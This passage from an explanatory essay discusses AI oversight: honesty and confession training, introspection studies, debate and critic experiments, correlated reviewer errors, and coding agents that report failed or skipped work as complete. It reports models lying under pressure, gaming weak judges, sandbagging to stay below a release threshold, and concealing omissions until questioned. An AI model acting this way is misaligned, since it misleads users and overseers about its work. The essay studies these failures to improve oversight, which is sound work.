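The comparison is weaker in other ways. Henderson had asked whether commercial interests would override scientific advice, and the refinery deaths were public. So part of the fifty-year delay came from people not acting on a warning, a problem that better judges wouldn't have fixed. Training also adapts a model to its raters, whereas lead didn't adapt to the tests people applied to it. And the late evidence about tetraethyl lead still applied to the petrol on sale, because the chemical was the same in 1972 as in 1922, while AI developers replace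 their products much faster.

### Twenty models before the first evidence

Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and one effect of each model takes five years to show. The developer will have released 20 models before the first evidence appears, and that evidence will be about the oldest one. If researchers need another two years to confirm the effect and publish it, the number rises to 28.

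Most of the harm is still to come when the effect first becomes visible. If every model has the flaw and the same number of users, then after five years the effect is visible only in users of the first model, who are one-twentieth of those affected. Even if the developer fixes the flaw that day, new cases will keep appearing for almost five more years. If each model has more users than the last, the visible share is even smaller.

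The old evidence remains useful if the flaw comes from something all the models share, such as training on immediate ratings. If it comes from a quirk of the first model, the evidence may concern a product nobody uses any more. Researchers may struggle to tell which, because someone who used the developer's AI for all five years could have used all 20 models. Zhang and colleagues' surveys spanned 20 months, long enough for six new models at this pace.

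Some delays are shorter. If each change makes code harder to extend, the problem may become apparent within months, and waiting a few weeks before putting a model into use can catch effects that appear in that time. For slower effects, developers need early signs, like the changes in blood chemistry that the Environmental Protection Agency acted on in 1972. Falling trust after two days or growing reluctance to end a conversation might be such signs. But an early sign is also a proxy, so training a model to improve it encourages reward hacking.

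## Whether a model can report a flawed goal of its own

Developers who can't wait years for consequences could ask the model whether anything is wrong with its work. The answer is only useful if the model has something to report. In deliberate concealment, the model withholds a relevant fact, such as having faked a test result. In silence until asked, it has the fact but doesn't bring it up, like the agents that hand in unfinished work and admit it when asked. In sincere error, it has misunderstood the task and done well by its own understanding, so it has no problem to report.

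Young illustrates sincere error with Alpha, a counterpart to the deceptive gardening system Beta. Alpha's owner wants native plants in a natural arrangement, but Alpha's training on rated photographs has taught it that beauty means symmetry and bright colours. It plants imported tulips in hexagons and tells the owner exactly why. The owner can see that hexagons are wrong, but if Alpha had instead learned a wrong idea of healthy soil, it would explain itself just as frankly and the owner might well accept the explanation.

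### What honesty training changes

A model can make a false statement because it is lying, meaning that it says something it doesn't believe, or because its belief is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. It took a model's belief to be the answer the model gave consistently to neutral questions, then asked the same question in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement. Ten well-known models from 2025 or earlier lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest.

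Honesty training brings what a model says ($S$) closer to what it believes ($B$). It can therefore end concealment and make a model volunteer what it would otherwise leave out, but it does not bring the model's beliefs closer to the truth ($T$). By Ren and colleagues' measure, a model is honest if it gives the same false answer whether or not it is under pressure to lie.

Training on mistaken judgments can even widen the gap between $B$ and $T$. Suppose a model assesses 100 of its own answers, 50 of them wrong, and human judges approve 35 of the wrong ones, which is about the false approval rate that Wen and colleagues found after training in one of their reading experiments. If developers train the model's self-assessments to match the judges' and the model flags all 50 wrong answers, 35 of those correct flags will count as mistakes. Training then favours the judges' standard over the correct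 one, for the same reason that it can favour the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

This doesn't have to happen, because a model has also learned from textbooks and working programs what correct answers look like. It might keep that standard alongside the judges', so the right question could still reveal the problem. But it might apply only the judges' standard, and then no question about its own work would reveal the problem.

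### Four tests

Researchers have four main tests for telling which case they are dealing with. The table shows the result each test should give if it works well.

| Test | Deliberate concealment | Silence until asked | Sincere error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Denial | Admission | Report of success |
| Have a fresh copy review the work | Fault found, unless the copy conceals it too | Fault found | Fault missed, if the copy has the same wrong standard |
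| Reward admissions | More admissions | More admissions | No change |
| Inspect internal activity | Sign of the fault | Sign of the fault | No sign of a fault |

No single result is conclusive. A model that is concealing a flaw and one that is sincerely mistaken can both report success. A search of internal activity may find nothing because the detector is poor, which is one possible reason the probe failed on Wen and colleagues' model. A fresh copy can also correct some sincere errors, such as a misreading that the original model made early in a long task and never revisited, so a correction does not prove concealment.

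### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting its faults. After the model answers a request, a further message asks for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

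OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of answers. Because this is a share of all answers, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 40% of answers, it would have left 11% of those violations unconfessed.

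According to OpenAI, almost all of these misses came from genuine confusion, where either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Both are sincere errors, so sincere error seems to account for most of the 4.4%, though the announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds.

In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

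*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the judge's weakness mattered less for confessions. On a hard programming problem, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat a 50% chance, so cheating gets more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest confession can point to the cheat, which is easy to check, so confessing honestly gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

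When a model confesses, it finds the fault and the judge only has to recognise it, but a model that is sincerely mistaken hasn't found a fault to confess. Barak and colleagues report that the model was more likely to leave out a failure that came from confusion than one that was intentional. In a small independent replication with open models, false confessions about word counts largely disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word first. So a better check is enough for some sincere errors, but someone has to know what to check.

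Confession training may also fail on subtle faults that the model does represent. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of discovering such a fault unaided, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model gets a higher expected reward by staying silent. To change that, developers would have to make the penalty for an omission more than five times the penalty for a misunderstood confession, or give the judge more time and computing power.

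In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, confessions got worse with training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to stay below a score that would prevent its release. That reason is the important part for anyone looking for a flawed goal. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly without disclosing what people didn't know to ask about.

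### Asking a fresh copy

A new copy of a model has no memory of doing the work and no earlier claim to stay consistent with. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A new copy of the same model then read each finished change, without being able to run the code, and estimated the chance that the change was correct.

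| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high and nearly useless for telling good work from bad. The copies would rate a correct change above an incorrect one 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the work may even have made the estimates less useful. For one task, a copy that hadn't seen a solution gave a 45% chance of success, because a solver would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible but wrong solution, a copy gave it an 82% chance of being correct.

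Kaddour and colleagues then told the copies to look for bugs before estimating. The share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case the estimate dropped from 85% to 25% because the copy found that a later step would discard the new data. A model can therefore miss a fault when asked a neutral question, even if it is able to find it. However, the estimates from GPT-5.2 Codex fell about equally for good and bad work, so the instruction did not help it tell the two apart.

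The copies were probably not covering up faults they had found, since they had done none of the work themselves and were also too optimistic about other models' work. Sincere error explains the results better, though much of it may have come from careless reading rather than a wrong standard. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, reports an obvious error. An agent described its system as being in a "strong state" without comparing its score of about 17 with the baseline's 3,395.

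More recent models have the same tendency. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks by acting in an environment. Their estimates became more accurate once the task was over, but they still generally overstated how much of it they had completed.

### Describing a learned behaviour

A flawed goal is a lasting tendency rather than a single mistake, so a better test is whether a model can describe how training has changed it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, or trained finished models further, on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that one model trained on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

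That model presumably already knew roughly what secure code is and could compare its new behaviour with that standard, whereas a model in sincere error has no such standard to use. The ability to describe one's own behaviour also seems to be specific to each domain. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a network can produce it, but separately for each domain. A model that accurately describes one of its habits may therefore be unable to describe another.

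Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe themselves more reliably. They gave known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, to hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added parameters, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. Finally, they attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

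One of these models had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of reward models, and had been trained to hide its aim. It reported 2 of the behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. But it never stated the goal that connected them, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor could perhaps have inferred the goal from the 16 behaviours, but only if they already suspected that the behaviours had been rewarded.

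The adapter also produced many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviours it had been trained to report, it tended to report some of those behaviours anyway. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested this kind of adapter on seven other hidden behaviours. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, and where it was near zero, more than 95% of the reports described the wrong behaviour. Their own method found all seven, but it needs the data the developers used to fine-tune the model.

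Experimenters planted all these behaviours on purpose. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines unplanned side effects instead. The researchers collected 213 published models that other people had fine-tuned, often for tasks unrelated to safety. An automatic judge scored how far each model, and the original it came from, went along with harmful requests. The researchers used the differences between the two scores to train adapters that report whether a model has become safer or riskier. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and on kinds of harm absent from their training.

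This is closer to the real problem, because nobody chose the side effects. But someone still had to measure them before an adapter could learn to report them. If the automatic judge can't recognise some kind of harm, the adapter will be trained on labels that wrongly mark the model as fine. An adapter might generalise from the flaws people can measure to those they can't, but testing that would require ground truth that the judge can't provide.

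### Noticing an internal change

Other research tests whether models can detect anything about their own internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity that a word such as "dust" produces in Claude models and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

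In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model before its answer, the model accepted the word as intended. So a self-report can depend on a model's internal activity and still be wrong. Here, the injected pattern was false evidence about where the word came from.

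A model that denies detecting something may still have detected it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an open model. The model almost always denied the injection, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's rate of reporting injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

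*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) doubts that such reports show awareness of internal states. The study added trials in which no concept was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with one. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injection in these trials too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart when given both as options. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence for privileged access to internal states mixed.

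If detection does depend on something being unusual, it is badly suited to finding a flawed goal, because a goal learned in training is always present, while an injected thought is a sudden disturbance. Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence on this. When they planted two behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the behaviours were already part of the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, the rate was zero.

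### Measuring deception and confusion

Young's formulas are meant to separate concealment from sincere error, which Young calls confusion. As before, $A$ is the system's goal, $B$ its behaviour and $O$ whether anyone is watching, and $H$ is the goal people intend. The mutual information $I(H;A)$ is how much knowing one goal reveals about the other, measured in bits. In confusion, $I(H;A)$ is much lower than the total uncertainty about $H$, but behaviour reflects the actual goal equally well whether or not anyone is watching. In deception, behaviour under observation reveals much less about the actual goal:

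$$I(A;B\mid O=1) \ll I(A;B\mid O=0)$$

Mutual information measures whether two things are related, so it can be high even when they never agree. Suppose owners want one of four garden styles, all equally likely, so $H$ has 2 bits of uncertainty. A system that always plants hexagons has $I(H;A)=0$, as the theory requires. But a system that always swaps the styles in pairs, planting a formal garden for owners who want a wild one and vice versa, has $I(H;A)=2$ bits and gets every garden wrong.

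The formulas are also a problem to apply to a single model. If its goal never varies, knowing the goal removes no uncertainty, so every quantity that measures information about $A$ is zero. Researchers would need many models with different goals and a way to determine each model's goal. Young acknowledges that nobody can observe these goals directly, and proposes a first test in a simple game but reports no results.

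Researchers can measure whether a single model's behaviour depends on being watched. They could tell it in half of the trials that engineers will inspect its code, and in the other half that nobody will. If it took improper shortcuts in 10% of the watched trials and 30% of the unwatched ones, that would be a serious warning sign. The plain rates are more useful here than the mutual information between the model's behaviour and whether it is watched, which would be only about 0.05 bits. The researchers also need a way to recognise the shortcuts. The model has to accept what they tell it, but Young cites evidence that leading models are good at telling tests from real use.

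If the two rates are equal, the test can't show whether the model is doing good work or is sincerely mistaken. Even when a drop in quality is known, its cause can be hard to determine from outside. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Such a model could be holding back or failing for some other reason.

### What a sincere report of success is worth

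Suppose honesty training has worked and a model reports success only when it rates its own work favourably. The more often it also rates bad work favourably, the less people can learn from its reports. In Kaddour and colleagues' neutral reviews, the copies gave high estimates to 72% of the failed changes. If we assume that they would give high estimates to 95% of the successful ones, and that 35% of all changes are correct, a high estimate raises the chance that a change is correct from 35% to only about 42%. A lower estimate is much more informative, since it reduces that chance to about 9%.

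The small gain from a model's report on its own work may disappear if people have already approved that work. If the model learned its standard from the same people, its report will tend to repeat their mistakes. A report is more useful when it describes a check they didn't make, such as a test on unusually large inputs, because other people can repeat the test.

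## Experiments with AI help for human judges

People can have a second model point out possible faults in a model's work and check these themselves, instead of relying on the first model's own report. This is one form of scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

The simplest method is a written critique. A model reads a task and an answer, quotes the parts that may be wrong and explains why. The judge checks each criticism, discards the mistaken ones and rates the answer. In a critique of Bun's new code, for example, a model could have pointed out the filename limit.

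A critic can also be wrong, and a judge who can't assess a criticism gains nothing by reading it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, each can attack the other's claims, and the judge picks a winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

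People can also break a task into parts. To judge a summary of a long novel, they could check a summary of each chapter against the chapter itself, then check the full summary against the chapter summaries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as using the combined answers to easier subquestions as the training signal for a hard question. Similarly, in recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on a task they can assess, such as writing critiques, then use it to help them assess a harder task. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

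Some tasks have no parts that are easier to judge than the whole. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of how to solve climate change. That question leads to complex economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions. A flaw can also lie in how the parts fit together, as when a detail in chapter 2 of a novel matters only because of chapter 20.

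### Sandwiching

To test such help, researchers need people who can't judge the work alone and someone who can. In 2021 Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable at a task than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3, which was trained on both medical research and uninformed social media posts.

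*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, and people had five minutes to answer each of these questions.

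| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

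The experiment was small, with results from four people for each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues left out one person in each group who had outscored the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, but real overseers of a more capable system would not have that feedback.

Help also made people too confident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers to the exam questions, 84 of the 100 combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but about 16 of those 84 were wrong.

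### Critics that find flaws and invent them

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find flaws in short summaries. For some summaries, people also saw eight critiques written by a model. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, so they still missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. The researchers judged about the same share of people's complaints valid in both conditions (73% without help and 71% with it), so people weren't just accepting more bad complaints.

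The study also examined whether models detect flaws that they don't describe. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing the better one: using the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each summary had a flaw, or having the model describe a flaw in each and people rate how serious it was. Using the yes-or-no judgement led to better choices, and the difference didn't shrink in larger models.

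So the models may have detected problems that they didn't describe. But a model could also predict that a summary is poor from cues such as its style, without identifying what is wrong with it. On two simpler tasks, one of them addition, the written critiques did better than the yes-or-no judgement.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied AI critiques of computer code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Knowing about the planted bugs helped them notice when a critique had missed something important. The researchers used these rankings to train a critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF.

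CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

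The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. When it flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of such answers. Part of the difference may come from the critic selecting which answers people reviewed again.

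These programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines. They also didn't train a coding model on the improved ratings, so they didn't test whether the help leads to better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and that consistent new biases could make RLHF worse.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about stories from QuALITY, a collection Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. A tool marked whether each quotation appeared in the text, and the judge was supposed to trust only those that did.

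Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges scored 76% and 48% in the same conditions. In consultancy, where one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions, human judges scored 78% and model judges 54%.

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping those that a model predicted the judge would like. This made model judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. Selecting for approval therefore doesn't have to make errors harder to catch if an opponent can expose them.

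The result depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, not better reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging a stronger model's arguments. Debate did better than consultancy in every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no improvement over the judge answering alone.

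In practice, a model would usually choose which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues studied such cases, judges in consultancy were about as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This may be a good tradeoff for training, given how often wrong work gets approved.

A judge's accuracy can also be a misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, even though the judge isn't supervising the model. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Suppose the judge gives the model's answer a probability of 0.8 when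 the model argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for a falsehood. The advantage of honesty is then $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$, compared with 0 for the judge who believes everything.

### What the experiments of 2026 add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic that could choose whether to agree with a proposed answer. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic reduced the false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference.

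The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less once they had a critic, and tended to treat its disagreement as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument after a single critique produced no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

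Human judges have a similar problem with arguments they can't assess. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were equally good at persuading unsure people of true and false claims. Arguments for false claims were less successful than arguments for true ones only when people were already confident of the truth, but people usually ask for help because they are unsure.

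Having a second AI argue against the first may help people judge unfamiliar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical subjects they didn't know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with the wrong general idea of the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead.

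Even after a debate, people chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. In a larger pool of judgements made after debates, those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the pool.

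Debate helped models less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave some models true or false beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of three. When all three were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

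Most of these experiments used models not trained to win debates. Such training matters because it lets a debater learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with standard training on feedback from an AI. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. It isn't yet clear which effect would be larger with much stronger debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which every method tested became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

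### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% ($0.1 \times 0.1$). If the second misses exactly what the first misses, both miss 10% and the second review adds nothing. Between these extremes, when each reviewer misses a share $p$ of flaws and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

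$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer misses a flaw with probability $p = 0.1$ and their misses have a correlation of 0.28, both miss it with probability $0.01 + 0.28 \times 0.09$, or about 3.5%. Independent reviewers would both miss it 1% of the time, so even this fairly low correlation makes the pair miss three and a half times as many flaws.

A shared blind spot could produce this correlation. Suppose 3% of flaws are of a kind that no reviewer recognises, and each reviewer independently misses about 7.2% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all flaws, and both reviewers in a pair miss 3.5%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would lower that figure only slightly, because they would all miss the same 3%.

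| Number of reviewers | Flaws all miss, if errors are independent | Flaws all miss, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

About six in seven of the flaws that two reviewers both miss come from the blind spot they share. If developers train a model on the pair's verdicts, the training won't correct them.

The correlation of 0.28 comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge whether the same claims were true and measured false agreement, where two models both accept a false claim. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the results from probes of the models' internal activity, after adjusting the answers so that both methods accepted claims equally often.

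Both models in a pair were wrong about 13.3% of false claims when the researchers used their answers, and about 9.1% when they used the probes. The improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was no lower with the probes (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers). The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had trained them on labelled claims and had not done the same for the answers.

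Using models from different developers did little to reduce false agreement. With the same type of probe, it reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different developers than for pairs from the same developer. It varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on who made the models.

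Gorbett and colleagues also cite 2025 studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable. This could cancel much of the benefit of better reviewers. If each of two reviewers missed 5% of flaws instead of 10%, but the correlation between their misses rose from 0.28 to a hypothetical 0.6, the pair would still miss 3.1% of flaws, compared with 3.5% before.

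The overlap may be even greater when a model reviews another model's work, a case Gorbett and colleagues didn't test. In the Bun rewrite, the reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code.

### When no expert knows the answer

Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they had the right answers or had planted the flaws. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a whole research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. Sandwiching isn't possible if there is no expert who can judge the work.

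Without ground truth, researchers could measure whether AI help made judges more confident or led them to report more flaws, but a misleading assistant could have the same effects. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a sound critique of a poor one. Researchers can plant flaws in work whose correctness is otherwise uncertain, but only flaws they know how to create. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods successful in experiments may work only on subjects where ground truth is available.

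Agreement between reviewers can't replace ground truth either. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Someone could use two reviewers' lists of flaws in the same way. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each reviewer finds 900. With the blind spot described above, 835 flaws appear on both lists and 965 on at least one. The ecologists' formula gives $900 \times 900 / 835 \approx 970$ flaws, which suggests that 5 remain when there are 35. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tried a related estimate based on agreement. On one dataset, of film reviews, it was too low for most pairs of models.

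They also propose a check that doesn't require anyone to know the answer. A model judges two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the check could establish an error rate of only 2% to 11%. It can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a model to be consistent can make the check less useful, because the remaining errors don't produce contradictions.

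## Evidence from software written by AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents have no answer key to check the work against, but they find out when something they accepted doesn't work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in April 2026 that he often left Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to carry out large tasks on their own, and that the work tended to feel like good progress until he discovered how little of it was useful.

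One agent ran a script to set up new development machines. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. Another agent had to write questions that take several steps to answer, but it included the result of one of the steps in the question. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the problem, then identified it immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

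A third agent had to merge several attempts at improving a numerical score. One attempt got its good score by blatantly cheating. The agent's summary didn't make this clear, so Greenblatt wasted time having it combine the attempts and tune the result. This agent, too, said there was cheating as soon as he asked.

The questions may have prompted the agent to make a check it hadn't made before. The failed script is a clearer case of an agent not reporting a problem until asked, because the agent had already received the error messages.

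### A refactoring that left the old code running

Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring, or reorganisation of a program's code. The program mostly did one thing at a time. He wanted it to use asynchronous code, which can start one operation and continue with others while it waits, and he wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. Opus 4.5 first wrote a plan that listed the changes to make and included testing them.

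It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests all passed because they still ran the old code. When Greenblatt tried a few things himself, they didn't work.

In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When he asked how the program now worked, the agent didn't mention the missing parts. It told him it hadn't carried out the refactoring only after he asked whether it had. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this and again didn't mention the rest, and he had to ask it several more times to check whether it was finished.

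The passing tests here were no evidence of success, for much the same reason as the empty log in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example, which looked the same whether the task had succeeded or nothing had been done. A user who relied on the tests and the report would have accepted the work.

### What training may have rewarded

Greenblatt attributes such behaviour mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The parts his agents skipped were typically ones where they were likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. Suppose a grader gives one point for each part of a task that looks finished and deducts one for each part it notices is broken or missing. If an agent attempts a difficult part and succeeds half the time, it scores zero on average. If it leaves the part out and writes a confident summary, and the grader notices only one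 time in five, it scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. Training would then reinforce leaving the part out, and mentioning the omission would lower the score.

The timing of the failures also suggests a habit learned in training. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. In training, a model might lose reward for exceeding that limit or taking too long. When an AI reviewer objected that something was missing, the agents sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist.

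Greenblatt therefore thinks apparent-success-seeking is a mix of habits that did well in training, aided by something like motivated reasoning. The quick admissions fit this explanation better than they fit a plan to deceive him.

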